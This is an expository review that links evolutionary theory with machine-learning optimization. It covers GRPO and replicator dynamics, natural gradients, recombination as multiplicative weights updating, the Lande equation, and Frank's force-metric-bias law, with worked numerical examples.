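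*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) models GRPO as a flow on the probabilities of different ways of solving one problem. In this model, plain GRPO applies the softmax factor twice. If each update also includes a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities, the factor appears only once. The full step is then a multiplicative weights update, and small steps follow the replicator equation. Without the penalty, the most probable correct method eventually displaces the other correct ones, while the probabilities of the wrong methods become more equal as they shrink toward zero.

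To test their equations, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on Python problems with a deliberately unreliable grader. Accuracy improved when the grader passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones and fell when it passed incorrect programs more often. This agrees with their equations, but the replicator equation predicts the same result, so the experiment does not show which of the two flows GRPO follows.

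A test with equally good options is more informative, because the replicator equation would keep the ratios between their probabilities fixed. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) used a small artificial task with three correct tokens. GRPO kept the total probability of a correct token high, but the three probabilities grew steadily more unequal, and did so faster when they started out more uneven. Chance also contributed, since even nearly equal options turn up in unequal numbers in a finite sample, and random drift alone can eliminate one of them. The dependence on the starting probabilities fits the softmax explanation better than it fits chance.

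*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) considers the usual training objective, which rewards correct answers and penalizes distance from the original model. Its optimum multiplies the original probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their ratios just as the replicator equation does. Models trained this way have still become less varied in practice, so the loss of variety probably comes from how training approaches the optimum rather than from the objective itself.

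However, the choice of gradient does not always affect the outcome. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies training without known correct answers, in which a model earns reward for agreeing with its own other samples, so each answer's reward is its own probability. This is a shared-interest game, and without any other term it drives the model toward whichever answer was most popular at the start, even if that answer is wrong. Hwang and Hwang add a term that pulls the probabilities toward equality. With ten possible answers, the model settles on the initial favorite if the strength of this term is below 0.1, and spreads evenly over all ten if it is above about 0.28. Between these values, the result depends on the starting point.

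The natural gradient and the ordinary gradient provably have the same resting points here, and the same ones are stable. In the earlier cases, several answers were equally correct and nothing else was in the objective, so every mixture of them was optimal and the type of gradient determined which mixture training reached. Here, the pull toward equality breaks the tie. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a related bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but made a single sampled answer less likely to be correct.

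### Conjugate natural selection

Replicator dynamics match the natural gradient exactly only if every type's frequency can change independently. This is impossible when there are too many types to list, as with any continuously varying trait. One solution is to describe the population with a few parameters, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve, but selection may then push the population toward a shape those parameters cannot represent.

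Raab and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent is the best approximation to the replicator equation that changing the parameters can achieve, a result they call conjugate natural selection. Let L be the loss of a type, so that its fitness is −L. Under the replicator equation, each type grows at the rate L̄ − L, where L̄ is the average loss. Any change in the parameters produces its own set of growth rates, and the error is the squared difference between the two sets, averaged over the population. Minimizing this error is a least-squares regression. The solution is a natural gradient step, which multiplies the gradient of the average loss by the negative inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

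For example, suppose a trait h has a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 0.5, and its fitness is −h². The replicator equation lowers the mean at a rate of 3 and the variance at a rate of 0.5. If the mean is the only adjustable parameter, the natural gradient also lowers it at a rate of 3, but the variance cannot change. This is the best approximation within that family, but its rate for the mean becomes wrong as soon as the true variance falls. If both parameters can vary, the match is exact for this fitness function. *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) proves a more general result for normally distributed populations with quadratic payoffs.

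Raab and colleagues used the method to minimize the Rastrigin function, a standard test for optimizers that has many local minima. They adjusted the five parameters of a two-dimensional bell curve, estimating the gradient from 40 sampled points per step. The replicator equation cannot bring back an option whose frequency has dropped to zero, but a bell curve avoids this problem by giving every point some probability. Exact natural gradients take a lot of computation for large models, because the work of inverting the matrix grows faster than the square of the number of parameters.

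### Frequencies and weights

With constant fitnesses, the replicator equation climbs mean fitness, which is a linear function of the type frequencies. This function has no local peaks on which a population could get stuck, however rugged the fitness landscape over genotypes is. If the fittest type is present at all, it takes over, and the population does not have to pass through intermediate genotypes. The loss of a neural network is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights, so these guarantees do not apply to gradient descent on it.

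If we treat every possible setting of the weights as a type, a single network is a population without variation, and the replicator equation leaves it unchanged. Tracking the frequencies of all possible networks would also be infeasible, because even 300 weights with two possible values each give more types than there are atoms in the observable universe. In Raab and colleagues' theorem, too, the natural gradient moves a distribution over options. If the options are networks, the theorem applies to a population of networks rather than a single network.

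The results about language models avoid this problem by treating the possible answers to one prompt as the types. But they mostly assume that training can adjust each answer's logit separately, whereas in a real model the same weights produce the logits for every prompt. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the replicator equation to analyze training, describes the equation as "an idealized simplification" of how the logits move.

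The simplification matters most for answers that a model almost never gives. Rad and colleagues point out that in their equations an answer with no initial probability can never gain any, and they conclude that this kind of training cannot reliably give a model abilities it didn't already have. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but an answer that never appears among the samples cannot receive a reward. In a real network, however, training on other prompts changes the shared weights, which may make such an answer likely enough to sample.

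## Sexual recombination as multiplicative weights updating

The replicator equation assumes that parents pass on their genotypes whole, but sexually reproducing organisms do not. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) showed in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* that when differences in fitness are small, selection still changes the allele frequencies of each gene by a simple rule, the multiplicative weights update. Computer scientists use the same rule for learning and optimization.

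### What recombination does to gene combinations

The model is of an infinite population of haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, with random mating and no mutation. Suppose one gene has the alleles A and a, another has B and b, and A and B have frequencies x and y. If the two genes were independent, the combination AB would have frequency xy. Linkage disequilibrium, D, is the actual frequency of AB minus xy.

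In a population of half AB and half ab, for example, x and y are both 0.5, so D is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An offspring takes its two alleles from different parents with probability r, the recombination rate, and otherwise inherits one parent's pair intact. Alleles from different parents are independent under random mating, so the new frequency of AB is (1 − r) times the old one plus r times xy. This shrinks D to (1 − r)D. For genes far apart, r is 1/2, so D halves every generation and falls to about 0.0002 after ten. The allele frequencies do not change, because recombination only rearranges the alleles.

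The Wright manifold is the set of all populations in linkage equilibrium, meaning those with no linkage disequilibrium. Twenty genes with two alleles each can form more than a million genotypes, but on the Wright manifold 20 allele frequencies are enough to calculate every genotype's frequency.

Selection moves a population off the manifold by making some combinations more common than their alleles would predict. Chastain and colleagues therefore assume weak selection, in which every fitness lies between 1 − s and 1 + s, where the selection strength s is small. Each generation, selection then adds disequilibrium of order s, while free recombination halves what is there. They rely on a theorem by the geneticist Thomas Nagylaki, which implies that the disequilibrium D falls to order s within about 14 generations when s is 0.01.

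They justify assuming weak selection by citing Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most mutations hardly affect fitness. The theory also attributes most evolutionary change to genetic drift, which their model omits because it assumes an infinite population.

### Genes as players in a game

The multiplicative weights update solves a problem about advice. Suppose an investor must follow one of several advisers each day, and each adviser's tip gains or loses at most one unit. The investor chooses at random, with a probability for each adviser that changes daily:

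new probability = old probability × (1 + ε × gain) ÷ normalizing constant

Here ε is a small learning rate, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chastain (2017), in *The Multiplicative Weight Updates Method for Evolutionary Biology*, reviews the guarantee that makes this rule useful. With 10 advisers, 10,000 days and ε = 0.015, the investor's regret (how far their expected gain falls short of the best adviser's) is at most about 0.03 per day, even if an adversary picks the gains.

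In the theorem of Chastain and colleagues, each locus (the position of a gene on a chromosome) is a player in a game. Its alleles are its moves, and their frequencies are the probabilities of playing them. All the players receive the same payoff, Δ = (w − 1)/s, where w is the fitness of the genotype their moves produce and s is the selection strength. On the Wright manifold, one generation of selection is exactly one multiplicative weights update by every locus, with s as the learning rate.

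The proof takes a few lines. After selection, the frequency of A is the combined frequency of AB and Ab, which is [xy(1 + sΔ(AB)) + x(1 − y)(1 + sΔ(Ab))] ÷ w̄. If u is the average payoff of A over its possible partners, yΔ(AB) + (1 − y)Δ(Ab), and ū is the population's mean payoff, this simplifies to:

new x = x(1 + su) ÷ (1 + sū)

The following payoffs give an example in which every allele starts at 0.5:

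| | B | b | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean payoff is 0.375. With a selection strength of 0.01, the frequency of A becomes 0.5 × 1.005 ÷ 1.00375, or about 0.5006, and B's frequency rises by the same amount.

An allele's average payoff over its current partners measures its mixability, or how well it performs across genetic combinations. Chastain and colleagues argue that selection favors the fittest combination in an asexual population but the most mixable alleles in a sexual one. However, mixability depends on which partners are common at the time, as Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) point out in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*. In the example, allele A has a higher average payoff than allele a only if more than a third of the population carries B. If A and B both start below one third, both disappear and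 ab takes over, even though AB is the fittest genotype.

The update also climbs a gradient. Lecture slides by Barton (2016) show that, at linkage equilibrium, an allele's frequency changes in proportion to the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. For two alleles in a haploid population, the change is x(1 − x) times this slope. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.00249, or about 0.0006. Mean fitness has no local peaks when selection acts on whole genotypes. On the Wright manifold, however, mean fitness contains products such as xy, and the example has two peaks, at AB and at ab.

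### Payoff, entropy and mirror ascent

Chastain gives a second description of the update. Let q be an allele's frequency and U its cumulative payoff, the sum of its average payoffs over all generations so far. If the alleles of a locus start out equally common, their frequencies in each generation are approximately those that maximize:

Σ qU − (1/s) Σ q ln q

The first sum is larger when alleles that have done well so far are more common. The second term is 1/s times the entropy of the frequencies, so entropy has more weight when selection is weaker. Entropy is highest when all the alleles are equally common. Lagrange's method shows that the best q is proportional to e^(sU), so each generation multiplies an allele's frequency by e^(su) before normalization. When s is small, this factor is close to 1 + su.

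If the average payoffs of A and a stayed at 0.5 and 0.25, their cumulative payoffs after 100 generations would be 50 and 25. With s = 0.01, A would then be e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times as common as a, giving it a frequency of 56%. With s = 0.1, A would reach 92% in the same time.

The same rule has a one-step form. Given the current frequencies q, the next frequencies q′ maximize:

s Σ q′u − Σ q′ ln(q′/q)

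The sum on the right is the relative entropy, a measure of how far q′ lies from q. Ordinary gradient ascent solves the same problem with half the squared distance, ½ Σ (q′ − q)², in its place. Mirror ascent generalizes this method to other measures of distance, and multiplicative weights is mirror ascent with relative entropy. It adds s times the gradient to the logarithms of the frequencies, then converts back and rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. For small steps, relative entropy is half of Shahshahani's squared length, so the path approaches that of the replicator equation.

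The small discrepancy between e^(su) and 1 + su also disappears if the payoff is defined as the logarithm of fitness, as in *Making the most of potential* (Edhan, Hellman and Nehama, 2021). The exponential update then matches selection exactly.

Each locus climbs a slope that depends on the other loci, which are changing at the same time. Simultaneous changes can prevent convergence, as Edhan and colleagues illustrate with a couple who want to meet at either a concert hall or a beach. If each goes where the other went last time, they may keep swapping places forever. When players use multiplicative weights and share a payoff, however, they converge, and the payoff rises at every step until they do. *Game changing mutation* criticizes Chastain and colleagues for not proving that their process converges or that fitness always increases. The 2012 paper notes that convergence was already known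 and offers an easier proof based on the regret guarantee, but low regret does not always imply convergence. Edhan and colleagues prove both properties for independent loci with fixed fitnesses. They also prove that haploid populations with linked genes converge, but they don't prove this for diploid populations with several linked genes.

### Are the genes really independent?

Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, object that the process the theorem describes violates the theorem's own assumption. In the worked example, AB makes up 25.16% of the population after one generation of selection, but it would make up 25.06% if the genes were independent. The population has left the Wright manifold, so the theorem no longer applies exactly to the next generation. The errors remain small if recombination is much faster than selection, but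 Meir and Parkes point out that a small s does not guarantee this when genes are closely linked.

They give a case with the same payoffs and selection strength as the example, but with A and B both starting at 32%. If the genes were independent, A would have an average payoff of 0.32 and a would have 0.34, so ab would take over. With a recombination rate of 0.05, AB takes over instead. Selection produces matching pairs faster than recombination separates them, and within a hundred generations about 36% of the organisms with A also carry B. This raises the average payoff of A to 0.36, but raises that of a to only 0.35.

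In reply, Chastain notes that Nagylaki's theorem guarantees approximate independence only after an initial period and, in some cases, only for a time of order 1/s. Chastain adds that the theorem assumes recombination before selection, and that some of Meir and Parkes's examples violate these conditions. The reply does not refute the case above, because Meir and Parkes obtain the same outcome whichever process comes first. But the case starts very close to the tipping point of one third, where a small error can change the outcome. With free recombination, the excess of matching pairs would be about twenty times smaller and ab would win, as the independent model predicts. The theorem is therefore a good approximation for unlinked genes away from such tipping points, but unreliable for closely linked genes.

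Meir and Parkes also prove a more general result, which requires neither weak selection nor independence. If selection comes before recombination, an allele's new frequency is its old frequency times the average fitness of the organisms that carry it, divided by mean fitness. The recombination rate does not appear in this formula because recombination does not change allele frequencies. If recombination comes first, the relevant fitness is a weighted average of the allele's fitness with independent partners (weight r) and its fitness with actual partners (weight 1 − r).

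This version is safer than the original theorem but less informative. It restates the multiplication rule for the alleles of a single gene as a learning rule. It also does not predict the next generation from allele frequencies alone, because the average fitness of an allele's carriers depends on how alleles of different genes are associated.

### Loss of diversity

Chastain and colleagues hoped the theorem would help explain how populations stay genetically diverse. They proved that random games of this kind have, on average, exponentially many equilibria in which several alleles survive at each locus. In a 2014 version of the work, they also suggested that the entropy term helps selection maintain variation.

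Nick Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão wrote a commentary to accompany that version. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) summarizes their view that selection has several mathematically equivalent descriptions and that biology and computer science could learn from each other. They were skeptical about diversity and, in a passage that Mehta and colleagues quote, observed that biologists widely believe selection cannot maintain stable variation in haploids, but that there seemed to be no formal proof.

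Mehta and colleagues proved that, for two loci, almost every starting point leads to a population with one allele per locus if no two payoffs in the same row or column of the table are equal. In the worked example, a population with A and B both at exactly one third is at a mixed equilibrium, but almost any disturbance would send it to AB or ab. Chastain later accepted that the mixed equilibria are mostly unstable, but maintained that entropy matters before a population reaches equilibrium.

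Even then, the entropy term seems a weak explanation. If the alleles start at unequal frequencies, the formula must use entropy relative to those starting frequencies, so the term does not move the alleles toward equality. It slows change but gives rare alleles no advantage. Diploid populations can keep several alleles for a different reason, mentioned in Barton's slides. Selection may favor individuals with two different alleles of the same gene.

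### What the theorem says about why sex exists

Sex has drawbacks, including breaking up successful gene combinations, so biologists have long looked for an advantage that would explain why it is so common. Christos Papadimitriou, one of Chastain's coauthors, joked in the press release *When genes play games* (2014) that it was tempting to say that "the role of sex is to enable this algorithm". Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported that Papadimitriou believed this was part of the role of sex, but had not proved it.

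However, Meir and Parkes note that asexual selection is also multiplicative weights, with a single player whose moves are whole genotypes. The regret guarantee is stronger for asexual populations. Edhan and colleagues show that an asexual population's long-run growth matches that of the best genotype in hindsight, even if the environment changes arbitrarily. In a sexual population, the guarantee compares each locus's performance only with what one of its alleles would have achieved in combination with the alleles that actually occurred at the other loci.

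The difference matters once ab has taken over in the worked example. The payoff is 0.5, and switching either gene alone would reduce it to 0, so neither locus has any regret, although AB would have a payoff of 1. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. Meir and Parkes argue that low regret follows automatically once a population reaches one, so the theorem implies nothing further about fitness, which can be as low as at the worst local peak. In their simulations of random fitness tables with eight alleles at one locus and five at the other, most populations did not end up at the fittest genotype.

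Chastain's proof of the regret guarantee also covers fitnesses that change every generation. In that case the population may never converge, so the guarantee does not follow from convergence alone. But it still does not establish whether a sexual population would do better than an asexual one.

The model leaves out much of what could give sex an advantage. An infinite asexual population that starts with every genotype already contains the best one, so it doesn't need recombination to create it. A real population is finite and lacks most possible gene combinations, and recombination can create the missing ones. Meir and Parkes cite a 2017 argument by Edhan, Hellman and Dana Sherill-Rofe that sex is advantageous because it helps a finite population sample these combinations. The 2012 theorem describes how selection acts on genes that already recombine, so the origin and persistence of sex need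 a separate explanation.

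## The Lande equation and the genetic covariance matrix

Biologists rarely know which genes affect a trait such as beak length, so they cannot predict how it evolves by following each allele. The Lande equation instead predicts the change in a population's mean traits from their heritable variation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of mean trait values and W̄ is mean fitness. The gradient ∇ ln W̄ gives the slope of log mean fitness with respect to each trait mean. The genetic covariance matrix G contains the heritable variance of each trait and the heritable covariance of each pair of traits. Lande derived the equation for one trait in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution* (1976) and later extended it to several. Multiplying by G usually turns the step away from the direction of steepest ascent, although Grimmer calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

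### From a covariance to a gradient

Suppose a single trait z has a normal distribution with mean z̄ and variance P. The covariance term of the Price equation gives the difference between the average parent, weighted by number of offspring, and the population mean. Breeders call this difference the selection differential, S:

S = Cov(W, z) ÷ W̄

Mean fitness is the integral of p(z)W(z), where p is the density of the normal distribution. If the mean shifts slightly, the density at each z changes at the rate p(z)(z − z̄)/P. The slope of mean fitness is therefore the integral of p(z)W(z)(z − z̄)/P, which equals Cov(W, z)/P. Dividing by W̄ gives:

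S = P × (slope of ln W̄ with respect to z̄)

This follows from Stein's lemma, which states that the covariance between a normal variable and a function of it equals the variable's variance times the function's average slope. The slope is averaged because a small shift of the whole population changes each individual's fitness in proportion to the slope at that individual's position.

Offspring inherit only part of the selected parents' average difference from the population mean, S. By the breeder's equation, the response to selection is S times the heritability G/P, where G is the additive genetic variance and P is the phenotypic variance. Since S equals P times the slope of log mean fitness, P cancels and the response is G times that slope. With several traits, G and P become covariance matrices and the response is GP⁻¹S, which reduces to G∇ ln W̄ in the same way.

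Fitness may depend on the traits in any way, but the derivation assumes that the traits and their heritable parts are jointly normal. It also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. If it does, the equation gains another term, and the mean traits can change in a direction that lowers mean fitness.

### A smoothed landscape

The Lande equation uses the gradient of the log of a population's mean fitness, W̄. Mean fitness averages individual fitness over the population's trait values, which smooths out abrupt changes. Suppose only individuals with a trait value above 0 survive. Individual fitness is then a step function, flat except at the jump. But if the trait is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, mean fitness is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 0.40 per unit of the mean, so the slope of ln W̄ is 0.80. If the heritable variance is 0.4, the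 mean rises by 0.32 in one generation.

Blurring can also remove peaks. Suppose individual fitness has two bell-shaped peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An individual at 0 is only about 27% as fit as one at either peak. But if the population keeps a trait variance of 1, mean fitness has a single peak at 0, and the mean trait evolves toward 0 even though individuals there have low fitness. If the trait's standard deviation were 0.2, mean fitness would keep both peaks.

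Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the equation without assuming normality by replacing the fitness function with its tangent at the mean. The gradient in the equation is then the gradient of an average individual's log fitness. The first correction depends on the skewness of the population and the curvature of fitness, and it is zero for symmetric distributions. This version works when fitness is nearly linear across the population, but it fails in the threshold example. If the mean is 0.5, the tangent is flat and the predicted response is zero, although the threshold removes 31% of the population.

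### Correlated traits

G acts as a preconditioner. Suppose two traits each have a heritable variance of 0.1 and a genetic correlation of 0.8:

G = 0.1 × [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If the gradient is (1, −0.5), selection favors a larger first trait and a smaller second one. The response is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4, 0.8 − 0.5) = (0.06, 0.03), so the second trait increases even though selection favors a decrease. The response points 53 degrees away from the gradient. To first order, log mean fitness rises by 0.045, compared with 0.075 for a step of the same length along the gradient.

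The reason is clearer if we measure selection and variance along the diagonals. Selection is three times as strong toward a larger first trait and a smaller second trait as it is toward larger values of both. But the heritable variance is only 0.02 in the direction that selection favors more, compared with 0.18 in the other. The population therefore moves three times as far toward larger values of both traits as it does toward a larger first trait and a smaller second.

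This detour can be temporary. If the landscape has a single round peak at (1, −0.5), the population starts at (0, 0) and G stays constant, the second trait rises for about seven generations. It returns to its starting value after about 20 generations and then falls toward −0.5. Lande (2022), in *Theoretical Population Biology*, notes that with constant fitnesses and constant variation the mean always moves uphill, though usually not by the steepest route. It moves uphill because no combination of traits can have a negative variance.

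### Directions without heritable variation

The population can stop short of the peak if some combination of traits has no heritable variance. With a genetic correlation of exactly 1, the two traits can only rise or fall together. The population in the example would then stop at (0.25, 0.25), where the gradient is still (0.75, −0.75), and would stay there until mutation supplied the missing variation. Gradient descent would do the same if its preconditioner multiplied one direction by zero.

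A genetic correlation of exactly 1 is an extreme case, but variation is often concentrated in a few directions. Effective rank measures how many directions the variance would fill if it were spread evenly. Vanchurin reports effective ranks of around 100 for variation among genotypes in genomes with about a billion positions. He also describes the variances as declining by a power law, with exponents between 1 and 2. By his formula, an exponent of 1.5 would give an effective rank of only about 6, so an effective rank of 100 requires an exponent close to 1.

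### Where the matrix comes from

Newton's method calculates the curvature of the function and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. It takes longer steps in directions of low curvature and shorter steps in directions of high curvature, and it reaches the peak of a quadratic function in one step. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, which avoids calculating curvature.

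G results from genetic and evolutionary processes and is not calculated to speed up evolution. Mutation adds genetic variance, while drift and selection remove it. Genetic correlations between traits arise when one gene affects several traits, or from linkage disequilibrium between genes.

*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) compares the heritable variance of 25 fruit fly wing traits with the variance that mutation adds to each. If only drift removed variance, the ratio of heritable to mutational variance would be about the same for every trait. In one set of estimates, the ratio is 72 for wing size and the median is 347 for the shape traits, so size has kept about a fifth as much variance, relative to mutational input, as the typical shape trait. Cai concludes that selection has acted most strongly on size.

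Development also affects G, because it determines how a genetic change alters the body. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* argues that if development stays equally sensitive to the same kinds of change, new variation will keep accumulating in the same directions. None of these processes is directed toward fast adaptation, and Chevin (2012) finds that evolution can eventually favor a G other than the one that gives the strongest average response to directional selection.

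### When G resembles inverse curvature

Selection can nevertheless give a population's covariance matrix the shape that Newton's method would use. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* considers a normal population on a quadratic fitness peak, with perfect inheritance and no mutation. Over time t, selection adds tC to the inverse covariance matrix, where C is the curvature matrix, with its sign chosen to be positive at a peak.

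Suppose the variance starts at 1 in both a steep direction, with curvature 10, and a shallow one, with curvature 0.1:

| Time | Variance, steep direction | Variance, shallow direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 91 |

The ratio approaches 100, which is also the ratio of the inverse curvatures. If Σ₀ is the initial covariance matrix, then by time t the mean has moved by (Σ₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ times the initial gradient. This approaches a full Newton step as t grows. Before then, the Σ₀⁻¹/t term shortens the step. Engineers add a similar term to the curvature matrix to keep Newton's method from overshooting. Newton's method can also converge to a saddle point, where fitness curves upward in some directions and downward in others, but selection cannot, because a covariance matrix never reverses the uphill direction.

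The match improves only as the variation runs out. In a finite population, strong selection leaves a few variants that no longer form a bell curve, and the formula fails. Mutation can replace the lost variance, but it changes the result. In this model, selection removes variance from each direction at a rate of C times the variance squared. If mutation adds variance at the same rate m in both directions, the two processes balance when each variance is √(m/C), so the covariance matrix resembles the inverse square root of the curvature. With m = 0.1, the variances settle at 0.1 and 1, a ratio of 10.

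G is proportional to the inverse curvature at this balance only if the covariance matrix of new mutations already has that shape. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* finds no reason to expect this. For example, on a narrow ridge in many dimensions, most mutations move off the ridge. Recombination can preserve useful covariances, but only at linkage equilibrium, which interactions between genes generally prevent.

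Cai used measured covariances of mutational effects on fly wings to simulate a case in which the mutations did match the landscape. G kept the shape of the mutational matrix, with variance concentrated in about 1.8 effective dimensions. Variation in real flies is spread more evenly, which is evidence against such a match in wings, although estimates of the mutational matrix are uncertain.

### Vanchurin's geometric framework

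Vanchurin treats the Lande equation as a learning rule in a curved space, where a metric defines distance and its inverse serves as the preconditioner. He argues that this inverse is the population's covariance matrix. To show this, he looks for the distribution with the highest entropy, given its mean and its average squared distance from the mean. That distribution is a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions, as measured by the metric. In other coordinates, its covariance matrix is the inverse metric, up to a choice of scale. But this conclusion follows largely from the constraint, which already treats all directions alike. A population with a different shape would require a different metric.

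Vanchurin then classifies learning algorithms by how the metric depends on the noise covariance, the matrix describing random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. A metric that does not depend on it gives SGD, and one equal to it gives the natural gradient. Adam's metric is roughly the square root of the noise covariance, plus a small constant.

Biologists would need both matrices to find out which algorithm evolution resembles. They have many estimates of genetic covariance, but nobody has measured the noise covariance. Measuring it would require records of genetic change over many generations and a way to separate steady selection from fluctuations. Even then, the answer would depend on Vanchurin's small-scale model, in which each genotype moves up its own fluctuating fitness gradient. An organism's genotype does not do this, so the model could at best describe the average behavior of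 a lineage.

### Measuring the selection gradient

The gradient is much easier to measure. Rearranging the derivation gives ∇ ln W̄ = P⁻¹S, which Lande and Stevan Arnold recognized in 1983 as the formula for a multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits. A biologist can therefore estimate the selection gradient from the traits and offspring numbers of wild animals without knowing anything about their genes.

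Suppose the two traits in the earlier example each have a phenotypic variance of 1, and the phenotypic correlation between them is 0.8. The selection differentials are then 0.6 and 0.3. Someone who measured only the second trait would conclude that selection favors larger values, because successful parents tend to have them. A regression on both traits gives the correct gradient, (1, −0.5).

The method can separate only the traits included in the regression, so an unmeasured trait can still produce a misleading slope. Svensson (2023) describes how the 1983 paper led to many field studies and to philosophical and statistical criticism.

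### Does G predict long-term evolution?

A population near a single peak eventually reaches it whatever the shape of G, as long as there is genetic variation in every direction. Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, therefore expected G to bias the direction of evolution at first and matter less later. He measured five traits in 67 families of stickleback fish and found the combination with the most genetic variance. The main direction of divergence among stickleback populations was 18 degrees from that combination, compared with about 68 degrees expected by chance. Across sticklebacks, finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the average angle was about 35 degrees, and the bias lasted for at least four million years. The expected weakening over time was not statistically significant.

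Later studies compared traits by their evolvability, which is heritable variance divided by the square of the trait's mean. An evolvability of 1% means a trait would change by 1% per generation if each 1% increase in the trait raised fitness by 1%. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* (Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues, 2022) found that 81% of plant populations had diverged in directions of above-average evolvability. Evolvability and trait function together explained about 40% of the variation in divergence.

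Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, extended the comparison to animals and fossils. Evolvability explained 30% of the variation in divergence among populations, 12% among species and 37% within fossil series. They had to estimate fossil evolvability from visible variation, assuming a heritability of 0.33. A 1% increase in evolvability predicted 0.46% more divergence among populations. Opedal and colleagues report 0.98%, but they measure divergence as a variance, which grows with the square of distance. On the same scale, their figure is about 0.49%, close to the 0.46% that Holstad and colleagues found.

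These correlations are puzzling because evolution has been far slower than the measured variation would allow. Holstad and colleagues calculate that moderate selection could produce the typical difference between fossil samples, about 5%, in 29 generations, but the median gap between samples was about 35,000 years. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* describes the same problem in a group of flowering plants whose populations have probably been separate for hundreds of thousands of years. With that much time, populations should have reached their peaks and the influence of G should have faded.

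Drift also moves populations further in directions with more heritable variance, but Holstad and colleagues reject it as the explanation because the differences between fossils did not accumulate over time as they would under drift. Alternatively, selection may have shaped both G and the direction of divergence, a possibility Schluter could not rule out. Holstad and colleagues find that the strength of selection around the optimum would have to vary at least 10,000-fold to produce the observed pattern, which they consider implausible.

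They propose instead that the best trait value fluctuates quickly within a limited range, and that populations with little heritable variation lag behind it. If V is the variance of the optimum, r is the rate at which the population tracks it and a is the rate at which the optimum returns to its long-run average, the variance of the trait mean is:

D = V × r ÷ (r + a)

The tracking rate r is proportional to evolvability. When r is a tenth of a, the variance of the trait mean is 1/11 of the optimum's variance, and doubling the evolvability nearly doubles that share. When r is ten times a, the share is 10/11 and extra evolvability barely changes it. The fossil data fit equally well if the values of r and a are swapped, so they cannot be used to tell which case applies. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that ordinary strengths of selection make tracking slow. The paper supports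 this claim with calculations but not with direct measurements.

Fly wings are harder to explain this way, because their differences do accumulate over millions of years. They also provide a direct test of whether wings evolve faster in directions with more variation. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* instead found weak negative correlations, −0.23 for variation arising during development and −0.15 for variation from mutation.

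Cai shows that selection on wing size alone could account for both the direction and the slow pace of wing shape evolution. In simulations of 20 populations over 20,000 generations, wing shape diverged mainly in the directions where mutation supplied the most variance. Strong selection on size slowed this divergence about a hundredfold, because mutations that alter shape usually alter size too, and selection removes them. A preconditioner estimated from wing shape alone would therefore predict the direction of evolution fairly well but greatly overestimate its speed.

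## Frank's extension of the Price equation to Bayesian updating and learning algorithms

The Lande equation multiplies a gradient by a covariance matrix, and many training algorithms multiply a gradient by some other matrix. In 2025, Frank used the Price equation to put both into one formula, which he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ̄ is the list of mean parameter values, which biologists call mean traits. The force f is a list of slopes of performance, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales them. The bias b contains systematic changes not caused by f, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. Frank presents natural selection, Bayesian inference and most training algorithms as special cases of this equation.

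### From the Price equation to the law

With fitness w scaled to a mean of 1, the Price equation is Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ). The covariance term is the product of a metric and a force. For one parameter, the metric is Var(θ) and the force is f = Cov(w, θ) ÷ Var(θ), the slope of the best-fitting straight line for fitness against the parameter. With several parameters, the metric is their covariance matrix, M, and f is the list of slopes from a multiple regression. Fitness doesn't have to be linear, because a best-fitting line exists for any population that varies.

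In the earlier example with trait values 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 0.5 and the slope is 0.2. Their product, 0.1, is the change due to selection.

The transmission term, E(wΔθ), is the bias. Frank splits it into the average change across all parents, γ, and the covariance between fitness and change, which he writes as Cβ. When the offspring of parents with trait value 3 averaged 2.8, the bias was −0.06. The average change accounts for −0.05 of this, since a quarter of the parents had offspring whose trait values averaged 0.2 below their own. The covariance accounts for the other −0.01, because those parents had more offspring than average.

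M includes all the variation in the traits, whereas G in the Lande equation includes only the heritable part. If heritability is 0.5, offspring keep half of the selected parents' advantage, and the lost half counts as bias. Frank writes that biologists often call Mf the Lande equation, but the two agree only if offspring fully inherit their parents' traits.

Frank adds the noise term ξ without deriving it. Fitness w in the Price equation is parents' actual reproductive success, so the covariance term already includes the effects of chance. A separate noise term makes sense only if we redefine w as expected fitness and move the effects of chance into ξ.

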